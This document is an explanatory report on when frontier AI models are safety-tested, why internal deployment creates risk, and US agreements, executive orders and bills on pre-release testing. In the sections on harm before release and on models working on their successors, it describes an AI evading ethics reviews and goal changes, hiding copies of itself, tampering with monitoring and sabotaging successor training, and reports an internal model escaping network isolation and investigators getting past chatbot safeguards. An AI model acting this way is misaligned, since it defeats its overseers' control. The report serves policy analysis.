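# Release-based and continuous risk evaluation of frontier AI models, and why internal deployment matters for regulation

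## Release-based and continuous evaluation, and the risks of models in internal use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They report the results in a system card, a document released alongside the model. Companies have usually timed this testing to a model's release, which is when they make it available to customers or the public.

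Developers use their models well before releasing them. Internal deployment, or internal use, is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, such as writing code or running experiments for the next model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch. Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic gave that model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally, so a duty tied to general release might never have applied.

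### One model from training to release

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. Further training makes a checkpoint useful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A company can train several models from one checkpoint. For example, alongside the version it plans to sell, it may keep a helpful-only model, which complies with requests that the public version would refuse.

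Once a checkpoint is good enough, staff start using it for their own work. The company may then give limited access to outside testers or chosen customers, and may later release the model. Anthropic gave one model a limited release and a general release at the same time. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

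A trigger is the event or date that makes a safety duty fall due, and points all along this path could serve as one. Most of the examples below come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The paper compares the written policies of twelve companies as of December 2025.

- Before training. No model exists yet to test, so the developer has to forecast what it will be able to do and get security ready for it. Sixteen companies accepted a loose form of this duty at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. As *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) recounts, they agreed to assess risks across a model's life, including "as appropriate, before and during training". Anthropic has since delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's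 *'Stop training new models'*.
- At a checkpoint during training. Meta runs an initial set of evaluations on a first checkpoint. Microsoft looks for warning signs during pretraining, when pretraining ends, and before deployment.
- Before internal use. OpenAI's framework covers AI agents that only its own staff will use, if they are a substantial step beyond the existing frontier. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule, under which a checkpoint could do no internal work except safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer had filed its digital fingerprint with an auditor.
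- Before release. Google DeepMind makes a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model.
- On a calendar. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter. Microsoft repeats its check for warning signs at least every six months.
- When a measure crosses a threshold. Naver brings the quarterly evaluation forward if performance has grown sixfold. Magic, a coding start-up, tied its full programme of dangerous-capability tests to a score of 50% on a coding benchmark.
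- When something goes wrong. Delaney and colleagues want a significant, unforeseen safety incident to prompt a new safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

Release-based evaluation is safety testing and reporting that a developer must do before, or because of, a release. Continuous evaluation repeats on a schedule, or whenever a measure changes enough, whether or not the developer releases anything. Despite the name, nobody proposes running a full battery of tests every day. A check before internal use falls between the two. Like a release test, it must be passed before a model can be used, but it comes earlier, and a company that swaps checkpoints every week may have trouble saying exactly when a model passed it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would reverse the order and require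 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor.

Most company policies combine several triggers for evaluation, and the details matter more than whether a policy is called release-based or continuous. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that METR quotes, which the company replaced in February 2026, called for a full assessment once a model had gained fourfold in "effective compute" (roughly, training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time as a stopgap because it had no metric for those improvements. Other policies mention testing during development without any trigger that an outsider could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Meta's framework 0% for evaluation frequency. Meta writes that it "typically"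 repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training, but it doesn't commit to repeating them after a set increase in compute or a fixed period.

Delaney and colleagues combine the triggers in one procedure. The developer first asks whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, perhaps because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or reasons in a form that people cannot read. If so, and the earlier safety case no longer holds, the developer sends the regulator an update within 14 days. A quarterly report also covers the many small changes that seem too minor to report individually but together amount to a different system.

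### Why release became the usual trigger

The practice of evaluating AI models at release comes from consumer products. Car makers run crash tests before they sell a model, toy makers check for parts that a child could choke on, and makers of medical devices run clinical trials. METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) uses these comparisons to explain why developers and outside evaluators, including METR, had concentrated on testing before launch. In such industries the main danger is to consumers, who are not exposed until the product is on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list the assumptions that AI law inherited from this tradition: development ends before deployment starts, risk comes from outside use, and duties begin at market entry.

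Evaluating models at release also has practical advantages. The launch date is public. The company has settled on one version and put its safeguards in place, so testers can examine roughly what customers will get. The results can shape the launch, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release and gated access among the options between a full launch and none. After launch, users, researchers, journalists and competitors find faults that the testers missed. Overseers have almost none of these advantages with internal models. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, and that staff can keep fine-tuning and connecting them to other systems without ever settling on a version. A regulator can look for a system card to learn whether a company skipped its pre-release tests, but would first have to know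 about an internal model to learn whether the company skipped a test before using it.

The car analogy fails because a developer of powerful AI can expose the public to large risks merely by possessing a model or using it in-house, whereas a car with bad brakes endangers hardly anyone while it is still in the factory. METR therefore prefers a comparison with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strong security comes long before deployment.

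*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes American rules that apply to hazardous materials before any product is sold. A laboratory needs a certificate from the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess Ebola virus, and must submit plans for security, biosafety and incidents to get one. A pesticide maker needs an experimental use permit from the Environmental Protection Agency before it tests an unregistered product. The rules for new chemicals are lighter. A company that uses small quantities for research must assess the health risks and warn the people it exposes, but it need not notify the agency. Before it tries the chemical on a limited market, it must persuade the agency that the chemical is safe.

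Stix and colleagues deliberately picked industries whose rules apply before a product is marketed, so their list doesn't show that such rules are the norm. The chemical rules also lend some support to developers who want light regulation of research. Still, the examples show that oversight of a dangerous product can begin before it is sold. Even medicine, one of METR's examples of the consumer model, fits that model only partly. Clinical trials come before sale, but drug companies file detailed trial protocols with the regulator before and during testing, as Kwon and Casper note, so the regulator knows about the drug while it is still experimental.

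### How internal versions differ from public ones

Refusal training, content filters and usage limits protect the public version of a model. Developers accept looser settings inside the company because they know the users, who are employees, and because refusals get in the way of research. Helpful-only models also have a legitimate use in testing what a model can do when it does not refuse. Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much AI help improves people's virology protocols. It also used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign. That version fell well short of running one autonomously, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. However, an employee with bad intentions and access to a helpful-only version has no refusals to get around.

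Permissions differ even more. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but an internal research agent, according to Kwon and Casper, may read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Some employees can also change its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how it behaves, and so could make it harmful, either deliberately or by mistake.

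The tasks that internal models do depend on the permissions they have. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples that companies have disclosed. OpenAI's researchers used the coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of that model's own development. The paper defines internal deployment by such privileged tasks, which include AI research, making training data, running evaluations and maintaining core infrastructure. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, instead count a system as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it.

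The choice of definition determines which systems a rule covers. Suppose a developer tests a model carefully, releases it, and then gives the same model write access to the code that trains the next one. The definition based on exclusive access does not count that model as internally deployed, even though nobody has tested it in its new role, while the definition based on tasks does.

It is harder to establish how much weaker the internal safeguards are. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that their account was speculative and that there was no public evidence about the permissions of internal systems. Companies have disclosed more since then, but they have mostly chosen what to disclose. In one documented outside check, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according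 to Charnock and colleagues.

### Harm before release

METR's essay describes three ways in which a model can do harm before launch, and they do not all call for the same remedy.

The first risk is theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which can be stolen as soon as training has produced them. METR points out that a developer can withdraw a public model if customers misuse it, and can end internal use if it turns out to be dangerous, but stopping a training run doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. Delaney and colleagues doubt that internal use adds much to this risk, since an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one and may be harder. That seems right about the difficulty of theft, but an internal model is worth more to a thief when it is more capable than the public one. Protecting the weights requires security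 that is in place before they exist. Testing matters here mostly because a company needs the results to decide how much security to provide, and a company that tests only for the launch gets them weeks or months late.

Employees may also misuse a model themselves, for what METR calls ideological or practical reasons. A pre-release test cannot prevent this if internal use has already started, and an earlier test may not help much by itself. Testers can establish that a model would be a powerful tool for a cyberattack, but preventing an employee from using it for one requires access limits, logging and staff vetting.

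The last danger is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR suggested in January 2025 that a misaligned agent in internal use could try to sabotage further AI research, copy its weights out of the company's hardware, or recruit human supporters by persuasion or coercion, and that some of this could happen during training. By late 2026 there was some evidence for this forecast. Business Today relates that Axios had linked unreleased models to the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model got past its network isolation. The company now assesses safety risks at several stages of development.

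METR asks developers to test models earlier, at minimum before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's capabilities so that they do not build one they cannot handle. It also asks them to secure model weights, monitor internal agents, and disclose how they manage the risks of unreleased models, and it calls for much stronger whistleblower protection. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* for the Brennan Center for Justice, likewise calls for safeguards that cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

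METR says developers should keep testing models before release. In its notes, it calls pre-release testing "likely a necessary measure", though an insufficient one, and agrees that such tests can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a model's public interface and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It objects that other measures get far less attention. Pre-release testing still matters a great deal, because release extends access from one company's staff to anyone with an account, and monitoring employees beforehand cannot show how well the safeguards will hold up against attempts at misuse by those new users.

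### When a model works on its successors

METR mentions the sabotage of AI research only briefly. Stix and colleagues describe what it could involve once companies use AI models for the research and engineering that produce later models (AI R&D automation).

In their example, a company gives an advanced system the broad mission of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more computing power and more freedom. Then it runs into ethics reviews, legal questions, and people who want to change its goal. Each time it succeeds by quietly working around one of these obstacles, the success reinforces the habit. By this point it also works on the code that trains the next model. It could alter that code, hide copies of itself, weaken the safety research that might expose it, or tamper with the monitoring. Delaney and colleagues list other ways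 to corrupt a successor, such as poisoning training data and compromising AI graders, and warn that the effects could compound over time.

Much of this argument depends on models scheming successfully, meaning that they pursue their own goals covertly and strategically without being caught. The scheming that Stix and colleagues could cite in 2025 was incompetent and came from controlled experiments. But if models can scheme successfully, a test at release comes too late, because earlier models have already helped to write the new model's code and data, and possibly the test.

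They also give a rough calculation of how much AI could speed up algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, so that after a year a developer needs only a third of the training computation for the same performance. They assume that the yearly factor rises to nine when AI does the research. Solving $9^t = 3$ gives $t = 0.5$, so the company makes a year's progress in six months. (They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it doubles the rate. Tripling it would mean a yearly factor of 27, and a year's progress in four months.) The inputs are invented for illustration, but if the pace did double, a company that evaluates its models every six months would make a year's worth of progress at the old pace between evaluations.

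In the primer's other scenario, people misuse their exclusive access to a very capable model, which need not be misaligned. Outsiders have followed AI progress partly by watching companies build data centres and buy chips. If better software alone produced a rapid rise in capability, they would lose that signal. A few people could then have capabilities in persuasion, cyber operations or strategy that governments neither had nor knew about. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive who shares unrestricted access to the next system with a handful of trusted researchers and gradually moves from using it for company business to pursuing personal aims, in the extreme case a coup. Corporate abuse normally requires many accomplices and leaves a paper trail, but in this scenario the AI system would do the accomplices' work.

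Competition may lead companies to keep models internal even without a conspiracy. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because their rivals would benefit too. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has announced that superintelligence will be its only product, so it may never release its earlier models, in which case release-based evaluation would not apply to them.

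The coup scenario is presented as hypothetical. A reporting duty would hardly stop an executive who was willing to lie, but it would give a government some chance of noticing that internal models were getting further ahead of public ones. This was apparently happening in November 2026. Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the companies' public models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

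## Testing before release: US federal agreements and bills

The US government has built its testing mainly around release, although models can do harm before then. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, does much of this testing. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On 5 May 2026, it also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major American frontier developer was then taking part.

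### What CAISI does and what it can enforce

CAISI evaluates models before release and can assess them again afterwards. It concentrates on national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. CAISI could therefore run the same tests on a model that a company never meant to sell, if the company chose to provide it.

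CAISI cannot compel developers to act. The agreements aim at voluntary improvements, and there is some evidence that they produce them. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, notes that CAISI reported finding vulnerabilities at Anthropic and OpenAI that the companies later patched. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* is more critical. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, and the documents published with GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit several discoveries to CAISI's British counterpart and none to CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because some findings may have stayed private. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June.

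The office is also poorly funded. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report in La Nación, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The office has no permanent director and has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the office more influence and money.

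Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That is too strong if it means such a review achieves nothing, since a company may well fix a flaw once it learns of it. But the May agreements set no consequences for a company that sees the results and releases the model anyway.

### Executive action after the agreements

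On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

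The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, which can happen well before a public launch or without one. This trigger would therefore have covered Mythos Preview, which a trigger tied to general release might have missed. It would still not cover a model that only the developer's staff can use.

The framework soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which made them unavailable to the public for nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration approved this in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two episodes together amount to licensing without a law, because OpenAI limited its launch just after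 seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully impose preclearance unless a statute authorized it. Export controls gave the administration another legal route against Anthropic, and OpenAI complied with a request. CAISI played a small part. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but that the decision resulted from a contest for influence among people close to the president.

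The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing late is more realistic because testers see nearly the finished product, but by then company staff may have been using the model for weeks.

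Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, and that who used it would be logged in detail. If this applies to the developer's own employees, the framework restricts internal use, but only for the month before outsiders get the model.

On 29 September the White House and six technology companies signed an accord on AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of voluntary oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment. But the accord doesn't set a common test or provide for a government auditor. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027,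 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### The bills before Congress

Several bills would write testing into law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the other three.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Power over release |
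|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House on 10 November | The NSA | Developers must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations, but may launch if the government misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July, since revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
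| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators placed inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

None of the four bills is law. Any that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Representative Jay Obernolte led the original FRONTIER Act with Representative Lori Trahan but has not formally joined the revised bill. In September, he hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

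Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress and appear eager to use their majority, but it is unclear what form AI legislation will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles that include a federal role in testing.

The bills also show how far opinion in Congress on overriding state AI laws moved within six months. The draft package that the FRONTIER Act came from would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, including the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override a stronger state law.

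### Three designs for a release test

Proposals for testing before release differ on whether the developer must take part, whether anyone can stop the release, and what happens if the review is slow.

The lightest mandatory design would require developers to submit a model to CAISI but give CAISI no power to block it, and the duty would lapse if CAISI missed a deadline. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI supported mandatory CAISI testing on the day of the executive order. A test without a veto would give the government information about every covered model, not only the ones that companies volunteer. An understaffed office could not delay a product indefinitely, and an administration could not extract favours by refusing approval. However, any response to a bad result would depend on other pressure, such as publicity,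 lawsuits or another agency's powers. CAISI might also miss the deadline fairly often with its present budget.

The American AI Security Act has a similar deadline but gives the reviewer more authority. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before launching, but could launch without them if the government missed the deadline. Two equally dangerous models could therefore be treated differently depending on how busy the NSA was, which is a reason to settle the agency's staffing before the length of the deadline.

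Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a review up to 30 days before release, the same period as in the executive order. Some in industry want a slightly shorter period. Carvao quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, asking for reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks".

A month may be enough to find dangerous abilities and try to break the safeguards, but it is short compared with the time models spend in internal use. A 30-day review of Mythos Preview would have begun about twelve days after Anthropic's staff started using the model, and a 30-day review of GPT-4 about five months after OpenAI's staff did. A longer review would help, but each extra week would also delay access for customers who would use the model harmlessly.

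In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much stronger regime in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares frontier models to airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

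Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the company's accompanying legislative proposal. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Violations would bring fines tied to global revenue. Anthropic also wants developers to publish regular risk reports and to secure their whole development environment against internal and external threats.

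The power to reverse a release is an important addition in Amodei's proposal, because a regulator could act on a danger that came to light months after launch instead of relying only on a pre-release test. The use of private testers is more open to dispute. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the American AI Security Act, says outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Amodei's proposal allows for a government tester, so this objection affects how a legislature should set up the scheme more than whether it should adopt it.

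The sanction that Amodei's essay describes is to block or reverse a release, but loss of control and automated research can both cause harm inside the company. If tests showed that a model was dangerous to use for research, a ban on selling it would not stop the company's own researchers from using it. The risk reports would at least make such use easier to see, and in November Amodei added a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.

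### Why release is a good trigger, and where the reasons stop

Model releases are easy to see, so journalists and rival companies can help enforce a rule about them. When the Commerce Department acted against Fable, customers noticed at once, and OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request.

The current framework loses part of this advantage because the threshold for a covered model is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given launch should have been reviewed. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that the government could publish screening criteria for AI models, as it does for export control. For decades it has published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that bring a product under export rules, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

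A model that stays inside the company isn't publicly visible, so a regulator would have to rely on the company's own reports, on-site inspectors, or whistleblowers.

A release test also gives the regulator leverage. The James Madison Institute points out that the government would be the only obstacle between a developer and its revenue. A company that has spent heavily on a model will answer questions and fix faults so that it can start selling the model. OpenAI accepted a delay to GPT-5.6 although no law required it to.

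The institute warns that an administration could also use this leverage to demand political concessions. The Center for American Progress describes a scenario in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, giving it early access to the best models before an election, but exclude the Democratic National Committee. These dangers are serious, but they are mostly a reason to put limits on the reviewer. De Mooy asks for published thresholds and fixed timelines, and Carvao adds appeal rights and protection from political interference.

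The power to block a launch gives regulators much less leverage when the developer doesn't need to launch. If a model is valuable because it speeds up research, the company can postpone the release and still get much of the benefit. A demanding release test might even lead the company to keep the model internal for longer. But companies with secret models usually have public products as well, and a law could reach them through those products. A fine based on global revenue, of the kind Anthropic proposes, would be costly even if the secret model had earned no revenue.

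The number of users gives another reason to test at release. Suppose that one person in a million would use a model to attempt a serious attack. A product with 100 million users would then reach about 100 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing even one. (The inputs are invented, and real staff also go through vetting.)

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, used ordinary access to get past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They obtained usable help with planning an attack from each in under 12 hours. The investigators ran too few trials for statistical analysis, and they also drew on their own experience and outside sources. Still, the result supports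 testing models before millions of people get access. It also shows that whatever testing these products had before launch did not make their safeguards secure.

The argument that fewer users mean less risk mostly holds for people misusing an internal model, even if some of those users have helpful-only versions. It fails for misalignment, because that risk depends on the model's permissions and the number of copies running, and both can be greater inside the developer than in any customer's account.

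The last reason is that some releases are permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and no agency can recall the copies. A model that customers reach through the developer's own servers can be shut down, as Mythos and Fable were for nineteen days. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open models. Yet the White House left open models out of its framework, so the federal government currently reviews only the releases it could reverse.

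An internal model is even easier to withdraw, because the developer can switch it off. If that were the only consideration, lighter rules for internal use would make sense. But switching the model off would not undo theft of its weights or sabotage of a successor model.

### How the bills treat internal-only models

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It would forbid developers to deploy such a system unless they took part. The scope of this ban depends on the bill's definition of deployment, which is releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a model for its own research without deploying it in the bill's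 sense, however capable the model was and however much of the company's work it did.

The bill would also apply during development, requiring developers to take part in the programme and, on request, give the department material such as code, training data and model weights. Officials could use this duty to learn about a system before its release, but the ban on deployment would not let them stop the company from using it internally.

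The SAFE AI Act draft goes further by having government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would also let CAISI require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They say the draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but until the evaluators were in place, the Secretary would need another way to find out that an internal model was dangerous.

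## Launch deadlines and the quality of safety testing

A company eager to launch a model will cooperate with a release test, but it will also want the test to end quickly. This time pressure is a large part of why Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues against tying transparency duties to releases.

Greenblatt argues that AI companies are in a great rush to release models and that launches are already complicated. If a company can't launch until it has finished a safety task, staff come under heavy pressure to finish on time, even if the quality of the work suffers. The company will also use safety researchers' time inefficiently if doing so brings the launch forward.

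Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk comes from internal use. But a requirement tied to release implies that the model was safe until then, and Greenblatt worries that people inside the company would start to act as if this were true, even those who know it isn't.

He would prefer quarterly reports and thinks that requirements that apply before internal use would make the rush worse. But he concedes that companies already test models and write system cards at launch, and that it may be too hard to get safety work done any other way.

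If Greenblatt is right, we would expect safety work to look hurried in the weeks before launches, and companies to hold releases to stricter standards than internal use. There is evidence for both, but much of it comes from unhappy employees or from how long testing took, which is easy to misread.

### From GPT-4 to o3

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched the model in March 2023. Critics later compared the testing of newer models with the roughly six months between GPT-4's training and its launch, but Delaney and colleagues note that this period included internal use as well as safety testing. Its length may still have mattered, because some of GPT-4's dangers came to light only after two months, according to The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, a short summary of a Financial Times report. If this second-hand account is right, a few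 weeks of testing would have missed them.

GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal, the company's leaders set the launch date and testers then squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun. William Saunders, a researcher who had left the company that February, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

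OpenAI denied cutting corners. A representative of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the schedule was tight and the team did not want to repeat the experience. That week was only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, had access to versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before launch.

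The preparedness team also had a fallback. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This partly answers Greenblatt's objection, because testers had less reason to overlook a problem when they could fail the new version without moving the launch date. The process was still rushed, and the team warned the advisory group that reviews the results to expect little time to analyse them.

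Staff rushed the tests because they had to finish them before the launch. The system card didn't have to be ready by then, and it came out on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. Until then, the public could use the model but couldn't read the full safety assessment. Separating a duty from the launch may therefore give staff time to do it properly, but it also makes the duty easier to postpone unless there is another deadline.

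In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models. The report relied on accounts from eight people, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless".

OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, which involve training a version of the model further on custom data. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports a complaint that OpenAI had run these tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included a result from such a test for GPT-4o but none for newer models. This apparent omission is better evidence of a decline in testing quality than the number of days spent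 testing.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee had also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of finished models, and the company answered that the two were nearly identical. Automation is a reasonable explanation for a shorter test, since software can run many prompts at once, but it doesn't explain a missing test.

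### How long outside testers get

Delaney and colleagues contrast six months of testing for GPT-4 with three weeks for GPT-5. They explain in a note that METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks, and that OpenAI's own testing may have taken longer. Microsoft's red team of more than 70 experts also spent several weeks on GPT-5, though Microsoft is not independent because it is a major investor in OpenAI. The two figures measure different things, so they cannot show that testing fell from six months to three weeks.

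Some of the published figures for individual testers appear below. They come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
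| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
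| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The disclosed testing times do not show a steady decline. The time METR had to test OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks between September 2024 and August 2025, and the Financial Times report appeared during that rise. Its sources may have been describing other testers, or OpenAI's own staff. The British institute's testing time at Anthropic fell from eight days to three working days in under three months. But companies disclose these times for only some models and testers, so neither trend is well established.

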